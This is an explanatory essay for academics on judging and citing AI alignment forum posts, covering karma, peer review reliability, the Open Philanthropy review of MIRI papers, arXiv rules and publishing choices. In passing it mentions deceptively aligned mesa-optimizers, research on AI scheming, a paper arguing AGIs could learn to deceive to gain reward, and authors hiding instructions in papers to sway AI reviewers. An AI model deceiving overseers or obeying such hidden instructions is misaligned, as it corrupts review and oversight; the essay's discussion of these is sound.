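The paper's academic format gave readers two useful aids, a contents list with a short summary of each main section and a glossary arranged by section. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Filan thanked Hubinger for the glossary, which Filan considered unusual for a machine learning paper, and told listeners that the paper might be easier than they expected. Hubinger replied that defining things had been one of the main aims. The forum version also links to the glossary, so forum readers benefited from work done for the formal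 paper.

Even so, many people on the forums found the text hard. Harth, in *Inner Alignment*, wrote an "Explain like I'm 12" version for readers who had found the sequence too long, challenging or technical. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) is another popular explanation, and calls its subject one of the "obscure and hard-to-understand areas of AI alignment". A professor new to the field can therefore start with one of these and read the original later. Free access makes such explanations easy to write and share, but the arXiv paper is free too. Harth calls his version unofficial, so anyone who plans to build on the argument still has to read the 19,000-word original.

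## Judging a post without peer review

An academic who has read a post still has to decide whether to believe it. With a journal article, an editor and a few referees have already made a similar decision. A forum post has a score, a comment thread and an author's name, and the newcomer has to work out how far to trust each as a sign of quality.

### What votes and comments measure

| Signal | What it measures | How it can mislead |
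|---|---|---|
| Karma on a post | How much voters liked it or wanted others to see it, weighted by their own karma | Voters may reward a conclusion they share, or a famous author |
| Agreement votes on a comment | Whether voters think the comment is right | The voters are whoever happened to be reading, expert or not |
| Comments | Which points readers cared enough to discuss | A thread without criticism may mean that nobody qualified read the post |
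| Curation | Whether a few moderators thought the post deserved a wide audience | Moderators choose soon after publication, before anyone has built on the work |
| The annual LessWrong review | Whether active users still value the post a year or more later | A good post that few people noticed is unlikely to get nominated |
| The author's record | How readers or other researchers received earlier work | Karma also grows with the number of posts, on any subject |

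Karma does partly reflect quality, but it also depends on what the readers already believed. Suppose 200 people read each post on some disputed question, and 160 of them hold view A while 40 hold view B. Readers who share a post's conclusion upvote it 30% of the time if the argument is weak and 50% of the time if it is strong. Readers who reject the conclusion upvote 5% of the time for a weak argument and 20% for a strong one. If every vote counts for one point:

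Weak argument for A: 160 × 0.30 + 40 × 0.05 = 50

Strong argument for B: 40 × 0.50 + 160 × 0.20 = 52

The percentages are invented, and these readers are fairly open-minded, since they all prefer strong arguments. A strong argument for A would get 88 points. Even so, a newcomer who doesn't know what the readers believe couldn't tell the weak post from the strong one by comparing scores of 50 and 52.

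On LessWrong, a post's karma mixes how much readers value the post with how much they agree with it. Comments reduce this problem by letting readers vote separately on karma and agreement. A comment with high karma and a negative agreement score is often worth reading, because voters valued it even though they thought it was wrong.

Votes also come quickly. In the discussion under *Review AI Alignment posts*, a LessWrong post, one commenter complained, without giving figures, that people read most posts within a couple of days unless moderators curate them, and usually upvote before reading past the title. A score that settles within a week cannot reflect anything readers learn later, whereas an academic paper can collect citations for years. Citations are flawed too, as the commenter partly admits, since a provocative paper by a famous author is cited in many rebuttals.

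The annual LessWrong review lets readers judge older posts again. Users nominate posts, cast preliminary votes to show which ones most deserve attention, write reviews, and vote again. They nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021, and the favourites in the preliminary vote included a technical report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. The delay lets voters consider whether anyone used a post's ideas, but a newcomer may already have relied on the post by then. Anyone can write a review, so a post may reach the final vote with several careful assessments or with none.

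An author's name is more useful when it leads to work the newcomer can judge. A statistician can look up an author's statistics papers and see whether they are careful. A pseudonymous author with 10,000 karma, by contrast, may have earned it with essays on productivity. The Alignment Forum's separate score also helps somewhat because it comes from specialists, but a newcomer may not know which school of thought they belong to.

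### Complaints about review on the forums

*Review AI Alignment posts* suggested using the annual LessWrong review as a trial for reviewing alignment work. Its author, who had helped build that review, reported that many people in the field wanted more reviewing, but was reluctant to set up an official process while researchers still disagreed about basic standards.

The post named Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher known for a newsletter that summarised the field's papers, as one of the people who wanted more review. He replied that he had complained about confused and poorly argued work, but doubted that reviews would fix it. He usually found assessments of a paper's details useful, but expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing at all. In his experience, forum comments rarely discussed the details, and typical commenters did not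 know enough machine learning to judge them in a machine learning paper.

Shah argued that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to catch the problems in a post. Another commenter pointed out that reviewers only had to make different mistakes. Shah accepted this, but still didn't expect them to catch the problems. The commenter's point matters to academics from other fields, because an economist who is a poor judge of a post on neural networks may still notice that its model of bargaining leaves out an obvious option.

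Shah saw too little attention to detail in comments, while the commenter who complained about hasty votes saw too much attention to the wrong details. In that person's view, someone picks on a small point, the argument that follows loses sight of the main claim, and established researchers feel no duty to review work by novices. Both can be right about different threads. In either case, nobody has gone through the whole post and assessed the claims that matter most. A referee has to attempt this, however badly, because the editor asks for a recommendation.

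Some critics go further and argue that comments and votes cannot replace peer review, even when the commenters are good. A commenter cannot stop publication, so an author can ignore an objection that a referee could have forced them to answer. If the two argue through six levels of replies, most readers never see how the argument ends, and the post stays up. The critics add that every academic discipline has adopted some form of peer review, and that a small community should need strong evidence before it trusts a substitute of its own.

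That last argument is weaker than the others. Disciplines could have copied peer review from one another, or kept it because universities and funders demand it, without comparing it with an alternative. The argument also proves little about what researchers should read. Some of alignment's central ideas entered peer review late, and an academic who waited until then to consider them would have missed the start of the field. The critics answer that a researcher can investigate an unrefereed claim because it would matter if true, but should not treat it as established. A minister or a grant committee without the time to investigate has more reason to wait for the refereed version.

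### Whether the voters are independent

Upvotes are stronger evidence of a post's quality when voters form their opinions independently. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, gives some reason to doubt that they do. It describes AI safety as a community with its own ways of producing knowledge, and examines four channels through which the community's ideas develop and spread: online community-building (which includes career advice as well as web forums), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A person who votes on a post may therefore have learned about the subject on the same forum, chosen a career with advice from the same community and entered its competitions.

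Statistics offers a way to see how much this could matter. If *n* people make estimates and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, the average of their estimates is as reliable as that of this many independent people:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With 100 voters and a correlation of 0.2, the result is 100 / 20.8, or about five. The 0.2 is made up, and an upvote is cruder than an estimate, but the formula shows why the fiftieth upvote from a like-minded readership adds little. Voters can also see the current score before they vote, which tends to make them even less independent, whereas referees normally write their reports before seeing one another's.

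Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a similar concern about research on scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals. A group of researchers compared this work with the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago, whose authors read too much into what the animals did. The group noted that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers that claim to find scheming, and that these authors already expected very powerful AI soon. Some of those papers are formal research papers, so a conventional format does not prevent the problem.

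Conventional venues are not free of outside influence either. The study by Ahmed and colleagues belongs to a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's introduction argues that a small group of wealthy industrialists constrains what mainstream computer science publications can print. A newcomer who distrusts the forums for their shared assumptions therefore has reason to ask who referees conference papers too.

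### What the forums do better

A referee's report usually goes only to the editor and the author, so readers of the published article do not learn what the referees doubted or which objection the author answered badly. If another researcher later finds a mistake, the criticism may take months to appear, in a separate article that many readers of the original never see. On a forum, the criticism and the author's answer appear directly under the text, sometimes within hours. OpenReview gives machine learning researchers some of this benefit, but a philosopher or economist has rarely seen a referee's report on somebody else's paper.

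Transformer is generally critical of the field's isolation, but it credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with detailed, good-faith discussions that conventional venues seldom produce as quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, by then head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. A prompt comment on a post about the newest model may be more useful than a better review three months later, whereas the same delay matters little for a proof, as long as somebody finds the error.

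The forums' best criticism is not always public, however. Shah wrote that he already gave feedback on papers he found promising, but sent it to their authors privately. He said that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to explain himself to readers of every background and would hold himself to a higher standard. Another commenter mentioned that detailed review of a post sometimes happens in a private Google document before publication. This helps the author, but a newcomer who sees only a short, polite comment thread cannot tell how many specialists, if any, have checked the argument.

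### How reliable peer review is

When a journal or conference accepts a paper, an editor or committee has read a few reports and judged the paper good enough for that venue. Shah describes academic reviewing as mostly about details, with a lighter check that the paper is new and addresses a problem the field considers important. Referees rarely repeat an experiment and may not follow every line of a proof, so acceptance does not certify that a result is true.

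NeurIPS has twice tested how consistent its peer review decisions are. In 2014, the organisers gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of them (26%). In 2021, the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery, they would disagree on 37.5% of papers (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), and each would reject three-quarters of the other's choices. The real committees did clearly better than that, mainly because they agreed on many papers to reject. But a second committee would still have replaced about half of the conference programme. An academic who dismisses a text because one conference rejected it is relying on a decision that could easily have gone the other way.

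The experiments measured whether two committees agreed, and both can accept a paper that is wrong. The papers were also about machine learning, which the referees were trained to assess. Committees might agree less often on conceptual alignment work, where researchers disagree about what counts as progress.

Reviewing has since become harder to do well. NeurIPS received about 1,700 submissions in 2014 and more than 21,000 in 2025, so it needs far more referees and is less likely to find a specialist for each paper. Transformer describes reviewing in computer science as compulsory, difficult and unpaid, and says that overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. ICML has extended its ethics rules to condemn this. It also forbids authors from hiding instructions in their papers that ask an AI reviewer for a favourable report. A newcomer therefore can't be sure that three people read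 an accepted paper carefully.

A commenter under *Review AI Alignment posts* agreed with the usual complaints that refereeing is slow and inexpert. But the commenter also doubted that alignment researchers got enough criticism from their friends, since comments from people with different assumptions are unpleasant to receive and hard to use. This is a good reason to want outside referees, even if many of them are mediocre.

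### When outside academics reviewed alignment research

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the kind of outside review that forum writing rarely gets. It was considering a grant to MIRI, the nonprofit that had built the Alignment Forum's predecessor, and found MIRI's work hard to assess. MIRI supplied five papers or results that it considered especially noteworthy, favouring work by newer staff at the funder's request. These were technical papers and drafts, not forum posts, but they belonged to the same theoretical research programme as many early posts.

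Technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside. It asked them about the work's argument, novelty, difficulty and clarity, and about the value of the results for understanding reasoning. The advisers also considered whether the work would help make advanced AI safe. Daniel Dewey, a member of staff, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the institute's research.

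Before the reviews began, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, estimated how the outside reviewers would respond. He later published his estimates and a reply to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016).

| Paper | Question it addresses | Outside reception | Soares's chance of a "good" reception |
|---|---|---|---|
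| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | How can software check proofs about software that itself checks proofs? | One very favourable review | 10% |
| "Inductive Coherence" | How should a reasoner assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved? | Two reviewers, neither much impressed | 20% |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Can a forecaster learn when the right answers arrive later and later? | Two critical reviews | 8% |
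| "Optimal Predictors" | What counts as a good estimate of an answer that is too costly to compute? | Very mixed, according to Open Philanthropy | 25% |

Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth result, because it was still confidential. It concerned logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving those probabilities over time.

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer of the reflection paper called it exceptionally well written and thought that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also noticed that the paper describes self-updating software as a possible use, although its authors had not built the proof checker that such software would apparently need. A less expert reader could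 easily miss this.

The reviews of "Inductive Coherence" were less enthusiastic. One problem in the paper is how to give a probability of about 1/10 to the claim that some very distant digit of π is 7, even though the digit is already fixed. One reviewer thought the theorems were correct and the general area exciting, but saw no reason to focus on the particular properties the authors had chosen. The reviewer also pointed out that the algorithm's running time grows double-exponentially, so nobody could use it. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. Earlier ideal methods could not be computed at all, so he regarded a very slow method as progress.

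The review of the delayed-learning paper is the clearest example of what an expert referee can add. One reviewer found several gaps in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depends on, and concluded that the result was not yet established, although it could probably be repaired with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor added clarifications to the public version. Before the review, Soares had written that he would be quite surprised if reviewers called the result incorrect. He was right in a narrow sense, since the reviewer expected the theorem to hold, but an outsider had found a problem that the institute had missed.

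The two outside reviewers of that paper also disagreed with each other. One thought a suitably trained postdoctoral researcher or junior professor could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, but would need a month or two to write up a correct proof. The other thought any competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. One named earlier work that already allowed unlimited delays, while the other knew of none. An academic who received only one of these reports would get a different idea of the paper's originality and difficulty depending on which one it was.

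Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its theoretical programme was less likely to reduce the risks of AI than other work it might fund. It compared MIRI's total output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It still recommended a $500,000 grant, partly because so few people were qualified to judge the work. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic about the work. This may be because he understood something the others had missed, or because he shared more of MIRI's assumptions.

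MIRI (2016) publicly called the reviews "generally negative" and said most of the criticism was reasonable. But it argued that two of the poorly received papers had led directly to logical induction, a more important result that most reviewers had not seen. MIRI added that if the reviewers could not see the promise of the earlier papers, it might have explained them poorly, or their importance might be hard to judge from those papers alone.

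Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a more ambitious defence before the reviews. He expected the ideas that eventually made AI safe to have very simple cores, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years. That may be true of some ideas, but a reviewer would react the same way to an idea that really was obvious. MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made progress. If reviewers are equally likely to be unimpressed either way, the reviews provide no evidence about progress. They still provide evidence about the proof, the missing references and the unclear motivation, which reviewers can judge without sharing MIRI's intuitions.

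A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier annual amount. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had also become less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement. Its advisers remained sceptical on balance.

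MIRI's supporters can fairly say that the first group of reviewers judged the programme before seeing its best result. A sceptic can reply that the funder kept looking until somebody excellent was enthusiastic. The review process was careful and expensive, but its conclusions depended heavily on who reviewed what. It was more dependable on narrow questions, such as whether a step in a proof was justified, so an academic judging a post alone should begin with those.

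### How to assess one post

The times below are rough estimates for a post of about 4,000 words that the academic has already read once.

| Check | What to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Write the main claim in one sentence, and note whether it rests on a proof, an experiment or an informal argument | 5 minutes |
| Status | Look for corrections, a later paper version and any entry in the annual review | 5 minutes |
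| Criticism | Find the most detailed objection in the comments and read the author's answer | 15 minutes |
| Later use | Follow the links from later posts, and see whether their authors test the claim or merely repeat it | 10 minutes |
| Earlier work | Search the academic literature for the same idea under another name | 15 minutes |
| Key step | Choose the step without which the conclusion fails, and check it properly | 45 minutes |

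All six checks take 95 minutes per post, which is too long to spend on every one. The first three take 25 minutes and are enough to decide whether a post deserves more attention. For 120 posts, the first three checks would take 50 hours, and completing the other three for the ten most important posts would add less than 12 hours. Doing all six checks for all 120 posts would take 190 hours.

An academic should choose the key step to suit their own training. A lawyer can check a post's claims about liability but should ask somebody else about gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Emailing a colleague takes ten minutes, and the best person to ask is somebody competent with no stake in the conclusion. If nobody suitable is available, the academic can still use the post as a source of questions, and cite it for proposing an idea without claiming that the idea is correct.

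A high score may reflect agreement more than quality if commenters praise the conclusion without mentioning any particular step in the argument, or if a detailed objection has gone unanswered or has low karma even though nobody has explained what is wrong with it. Another sign is that nearly all the links from later posts come from people who already held the same view. A LessWrong score far above the specialists' score on the Alignment Forum is also a sign, although this can also happen when a post is written for a general audience. The most useful test is to imagine that the same evidence and reasoning supported the opposite conclusion and ask whether these readers would still have upvoted the post, which takes only a minute or two.

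## Citing posts and turning them into papers

Academics who build on a post have to cite it, often in a paper whose referees have never heard of LessWrong. Those who go on to do their own alignment research must also decide whether to publish it as a post, a preprint or a refereed paper.

### What a citation needs

Scholars cite a source so that readers can check a claim and see who had an idea first. Readers need to know who wrote the text and when. They also need to be able to find, perhaps many years later, the same words the scholar read.

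| Requirement | Forum post | arXiv preprint | Journal article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Sometimes only a pseudonym | Names, often with affiliations | Names and affiliations |
| Date | Date of first posting | Date of every version | Date of publication |
| Stable text | The author can edit it at any time | Each numbered version stays as it was | The publisher normally marks corrections |
| Permanence | Depends on the site and the author | arXiv keeps old versions and uses outside preservation services | Publishers and libraries keep copies |

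A post's biggest weakness as a source is that its text can change. Even two official versions of one work can differ. "Risks from Learned Optimization", for example, translates *mesa* differently in its two versions. A scholar who quotes one version and links to the other will seem to have misquoted the work.

A student writing a dissertation on AI and law asked LessWrong users for help with a paragraph justifying the site as a source. The student had found ideas there that appeared nowhere else, and thought it snobbish to treat LessWrong as just another website. The student also hoped to find mainstream publications that credit the site with starting alignment research.

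One commenter advised against defending the site as a whole, because its posts range from something like a news report to something like an unrefereed paper or a textbook chapter, and each needs its own justification. Scholars already cite a doctor's report of a single case or a company's white paper when it suits their purpose. The simplest suggestion in the thread was to cite a post as a blog entry, an item type in the reference manager Zotero.

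The reply is right, and the purpose of the citation matters even more than the type of post. If the student writes that a forum author proposed a certain test for deceptive AI, examiners can reasonably accept the post as a primary source, because no referee needs to confirm that the author proposed it. They can reasonably question the citation if the student writes that the test works, since the post supports that claim only as well as its evidence does.

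Supervisors may also object to citing a post because of what else appears on the same forum. Transformer notes that LessWrong hosts posts on transhumanism and "techno-eugenics" as well as alignment research. It also quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who wrote on the forum that some of the claims made there lead established researchers to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little and feel certain. A forum's reputation is a poor reason to reject a particular argument, but a junior academic may still have to deal with the objection.

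A few habits make a citation safer:

- Check whether the author later turned the post into a paper. If so, cite the paper for the claim and the post for the date of the idea.
- Save a copy in a public web archive on the day of reading, and give that date in the reference.
- Give the pseudonym as it appears on the post, and add a real name only if the author has made the connection public.
- Quote the sentence that matters, so that readers can recognise the argument if the post changes.
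- Cite a comment under its own author and date, because the person who made the decisive point may not have written the post.

This takes about ten minutes per post. A scholar citing a journal article normally gets the same protection from the publisher.

### The hours between a post and a preprint

Authors can solve most of these problems by putting their work on arXiv. One alignment researcher urged forum writers to do this more often, arguing that a preprint reaches people outside the alignment community, some of whom will build on the work or criticise it. Their citations then attract more readers, who add more citations. Posting on arXiv also makes the work easier to find through Google Scholar. A conference paper would bring more recognition but take much more effort.

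The researcher wanted only a minority of posts on arXiv, those that would look like they belonged there and were intended for readers beyond LessWrong. If a post already looked like a paper, making a PDF and submitting it could take an hour or less. Some estimates in the comments were much higher.

| Task | What the estimate covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting a finished paper | Uploading it, for an author with 28 papers on arXiv | Under 15 minutes |
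| Converting a post on why people study the theory of idealised agents | The first author's logged time | 89 hours |
| The same conversion | The co-author's later guess at their own share | 20 to 60 hours |
| Converting a post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once it becomes a target | Extending, formatting and polishing by several people | About 100 hours |
| Turning a series on modelling AI risk into a report | Editing, without conversion to an academic format | A few dozen hours and about $2,000 |
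| Converting a post on grokking, in which a network generalises long after memorising its training data | Paying somebody to format it in LaTeX, a typesetting system common in mathematics and computer science | About $200 |

The 15 minutes and the 89 hours cover different tasks, since the experienced author began with a finished paper and the other author began with a forum post.

The agent paper's co-author put the total conversion time at "closer to 150" hours. That is about the top of the range, since the two shares add up to between 109 hours (89 + 20) and 149 (89 + 60). The first author guessed that writing the original post had taken less than 20 hours, not counting reading and thinking done for a larger project. By these figures, converting the post into a paper took at least five times as long as writing it.

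Formatting accounts for only part of that time. The co-author recalled that much of it went into writing new material, drawing figures and adding citations, and considered these real improvements. Making the style more scholarly and struggling with LaTeX margins seemed a waste to the co-author. Nobody recorded how much time went into each kind of work. If half went into improvements, the academic style and formatting took about 55 to 75 hours.

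The benefit also varied. The Goodhart paper received seven citations in its first year and another 50 by the time of the discussion. Google showed no citations yet for two other posts that the same author had turned into papers, though both papers were less than two years old.

Established academics already know how to write a paper in their own field, so they should need fewer hours to turn a post into one than a forum regular who has never written a paper. They can also avoid most of that work by writing the paper first and then posting a summary on the forum, which mainly requires cutting and simplifying.

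### What arXiv accepts

Good research in the right file format can still fail to get onto arXiv. Moderators first rejected a PDF printed from the grokking post's web page, calling it a "blog post", which arXiv does not accept. They then rejected a LaTeX version too, although one moderator had apparently liked the content. The research was good enough for a major conference, since a rewritten version appeared at ICLR in 2023.

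Another researcher hired somebody to turn a long forum series on brain-like AI into a PDF, but arXiv rejected it without giving a reason. The researcher suspected the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the mix of disciplines, and posted the series on OSF, another free repository.

A commenter who seemed to know the arXiv moderators' views gave stricter advice than the original proposal. The commenter said authors should use the format of a major machine learning conference, send conceptual work to the section on computers and society, and generally leave out anything that took less than 300 hours. The Goodhart post took well under 300 hours of specific work by its authors' estimate, so the threshold is at best a rough guide. Other users pointed to alignment papers that arXiv had accepted despite mediocre formatting.

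Appearance probably matters because moderators have so many papers to screen. According to Physics Today, monthly submissions to arXiv are growing, partly because of AI-written papers. A moderator in a hurry can see that a text looks like a blog post but can hardly tell whether its argument is new.

arXiv's rules have become stricter since that discussion. In *Attention Authors* (2025), a notice dated 31 October, arXiv announced that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had refereed and accepted them. Review articles survey existing research, while position papers argue for a view. Authors must supply proof of acceptance, and arXiv will probably reject the paper without it, according to The Decoder. 404 Media reports that arXiv made the change because of a flood of low-effort papers that were "little more than annotated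 bibliographies".

This matters a lot for alignment because many of its best-known posts argue for a view about future AI systems or bring together earlier arguments. People who write such posts can no longer count on arXiv to reach academics before peer review. Posts that report an experiment or prove a theorem are unaffected.

Academics can use other repositories. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the rule by offering Stanford authors immediate publication and a DOI, a permanent identifier that other scholars can cite. Many universities have a similar service, but independent researchers on the forums usually have no university affiliation.

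Since 21 January 2026, first-time arXiv authors have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Jones, 2026). Before then, a university email address was often enough. Researchers who have already posted in the same disciplinary section are exempt. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones, a science journalist, that the change was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish.

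According to arXiv's page *Math Endorsement*, mathematicians can still get an automatic endorsement if they have an institutional email address and have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted. Everyone else has to ask for an endorsement, and one is enough. A link on each paper's abstract page shows which of its authors can endorse. Endorsers should know the applicant or look at their paper, but they do not have to check that it is correct.

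A machine learning professor will rarely notice the new requirement, but a philosopher or lawyer with no papers on arXiv, even after publishing for twenty years, may need to ask a stranger in computer science for a favour. Asking might take an afternoon and a week's wait, which is short compared with 89 hours of rewriting.

Authors who use a language model to save some of those hours also risk being banned from arXiv. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported in May that arXiv bans authors for a year if it finds "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted unchecked AI output. After the ban, they need acceptance from a refereed venue before they can post again. The examples of such evidence in CERN Courier (2026) include citations of papers that do not exist and a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers.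 Anyone who asks a model to turn a post's links into a formal bibliography should therefore open every reference.

### Whether alignment researchers should write for academics

Krueger argued for academic publishing in a 2023 LessWrong post. When he urged researchers outside universities to publish in machine learning venues, they told him they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy. He replied that people they had never met might have useful expertise, and that machine learning researchers were becoming much more interested in safety. He concluded that funders might have to make their money conditional on readable results.

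He also suggested, in what he called a cynical view, that staying out of journals protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to talk to the people who know what hasn't been written down, and no stronger researcher arrives to show that the work is wrong. Commenters found this far-fetched. They said that anyone can follow a link to a forum post, while paywalls and academic prose keep more people out. One suggested more simply that people exaggerate the drawbacks of writing papers because they find it boring and frustrating.

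A full-time alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience disagreed with Krueger's main argument. He had a doctorate, but after two years in the field he had written no refereed papers about his alignment work and planned none. He argued that for some projects, getting results into a machine learning conference would halve the amount of research and discussion with fellow specialists, or cut it further if it changed which problems people chose. He compared alignment researchers to climate modellers, who he said should mostly write for each other and let people who are good at explaining present the results to everyone else.

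He had found other ways to reach neuroscientists, by reading their papers closely and talking to them. One told him he might be the first person outside the project, apart from the referees, to have read the paper in detail. He was confident that more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had put the same effort into journal articles. He gave no figures, and people who dislike a format tend to underrate it, but he had at least tried an alternative.

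A commenter who writes for both journals and forums answered that few people are so energetic, and that most would reach more outsiders with a paper. Young researchers without a doctorate, the commenter added, need a record that strangers can assess. The commenter also found that writing for referees demanded clearer thinking, and said forum authors can believe they are making progress when a referee would quickly show that somebody had already done the work. The commenter suggested putting a paper on arXiv and sending it to a journal at the same time, then deciding whether to continue with the journal once the referees' reports arrived.

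The two also disagreed about whose time to count. The author does the work of converting a post into a paper, while most of the benefit goes to readers. Suppose a paper version saves each outside academic three hours of looking up terms and earlier posts. A conversion that takes 109 to 149 hours then saves more time than it takes once 37 to 50 such people have read it. An author who considers only their own time will leave the post as it is, even if several hundred academics would have read the paper.

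As the neuroscience-minded researcher pointed out, academics are also rewarded for things that do little for their field, such as making results sound more original than they are or splitting one finding into several papers. Tying money to publications could bring those habits into alignment research. Krueger's proposal makes the most sense for finished work that outsiders could use, and the least for early ideas that may be dropped within a month.

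Both sides were mainly discussing people already in alignment. An established academic, by contrast, already knows how to write papers and has an employer who counts them. For that person, a paper is often easier to write than a forum post, which requires learning what forum readers already know and expect.

### The dispute over insularity

Transformer's article on the field's insularity gives the history behind Krueger's complaint. Universities developed much of the science behind modern AI, but they cannot match companies' computing power and salaries, and their schedules are slow for research on models that change every few months. Researchers who expected very powerful AI within a few years were reluctant to spend months on papers, so they trained newcomers, raised money and published within their own network instead.

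Transformer argues that informal publishing has brought speed at the expense of scrutiny and public trust. It reports that researchers in natural language processing are frustrated with newcomers to interpretability, who pay little attention to mainstream academic venues and tend to rediscover existing methods. An academic who enters alignment from that field may therefore find forum posts that repeat their colleagues' work under new names, and have to decide whether to cite both.

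The article also describes how a few donors fund much of the field. Coefficient Giving alone has committed more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the criticism at least does not come from a hostile outsider.

Several readers objected in the comments under Transformer's article. One said that most participants in MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, publish at a main conference, and that those who don't are doing work that academics find uninteresting. The same reader mentioned that the UK's AI Security Institute is trying to involve traditional academics, including through a £15 million grant round that could fund only half the projects the institute wanted to support. Another reader thought the criticism was a few years out of date, because training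 organisations now recruit well beyond the original community. That reader also doubted that a fair comparison would show academia to be less insular.

These objections weaken the article's account of current experimental research. But the commenters gave no publication figures, and trainees' conference papers are weak evidence about older conceptual posts, which academics still have to read and cite as they are. A reader who runs an AI safety programme agreed with the article and complained that the community spends too little time checking its reasoning and assumptions.

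### One argument in three formats

Richard Ngo has published the same argument as a forum post, a preprint and a conference paper. He wrote the forum sequence "AGI safety from first principles", which is on Hobbhahn's list of useful texts for academics. His later report, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022), is shorter and written for people who know machine learning. It presents earlier arguments about misalignment through a hypothetical training process for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Ngo credited this framing to a report by Ajeya Cotra.

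The forum version is dated 11 August 2022. Nineteen days later, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) put a preprint with the same title on arXiv. The refereed version (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) appeared at ICLR in May 2024, about 21 months after the forum post.

| Version | Authors | What the opening summary claims |
|---|---|---|
| Forum report, August 2022 | Ngo | Without substantial action, AGIs "will likely" pursue very undesirable goals |
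| ICLR paper, May 2024 | Ngo, Chan and Mindermann | "Hypothetical AGI systems" could learn to act deceptively to receive higher reward |
| Eighth arXiv version, May 2025 | Ngo, Chan and Mindermann | Without substantial effort, AGIs "could learn" goals that conflict with human interests |

The refereed paper makes a more cautious claim than the forum report. Its summary raises the question of how hard it would be to give such systems the right goals, and describes what they could learn rather than predicting what they will do. The change might have come from co-authors, referees or the authors' own second thoughts. Critics of Ngo's position should quote the later wording, but a historian of the idea would also need the August 2022 post.

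The paper also gained the outward signs that academics look for. The first page of the ICLR version by Ngo and colleagues lists affiliations with OpenAI, Berkeley, Oxford and the Mila institute. A catalogue of machine learning papers provides a reference to it that scholars can paste into a bibliography, whereas anyone citing the forum report has to write the reference by hand and may have to defend it.

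Even so, the preprint kept changing for a year after the conference. Because arXiv numbers and dates each version, a scholar can cite the eighth version and a reader can find that exact text. The forum report has only a single posting date, which isn't enough to identify the exact text a scholar cited.

The authors could probably not take the same route today. They call the ICLR version a position paper, so arXiv's computer science section would now ask for proof of acceptance before posting it. ICLR announced its decisions in January 2024, more than 16 months after the preprint appeared. For most of that time, machine learning researchers would have had to read the argument on a forum or some other site.

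### A journal for alignment research

The Alignment Journal's founders want to give authors the speed of a forum and a publication that universities recognise. They plan to motivate reviewers by paying them, probably $500 to $2,000 per review. One proposed schedule starts with $100 plus $20 per page, doubles that for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. For a 20-page paper, a standard review delivered in three weeks would earn $600, and an excellent one delivered in two weeks would earn $1,200.

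The founders expect to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, or 1.5% to 6% of what they estimate a typical paper costs to produce in the United States. They acknowledge that payment could cause disputes over review quality, and that many government researchers and foreign students cannot accept it. Those reviewers could direct the money to a charity, but this is a weaker incentive.

Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a manuscript, and under the tentative plan the journal publishes their names by default if it accepts the paper. This should discourage lazy reviews while letting a junior researcher criticise a senior one in private. But reviewers of rejected papers stay anonymous, so the plan does less to prevent unfair rejections.

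The reviewer abstract may be the most useful feature for a newcomer. One reviewer of each accepted paper earns an extra $300 for summarizing the paper's strengths, weaknesses, relation to earlier work and likely readers. The authors don't have to agree with the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't accept the wording.

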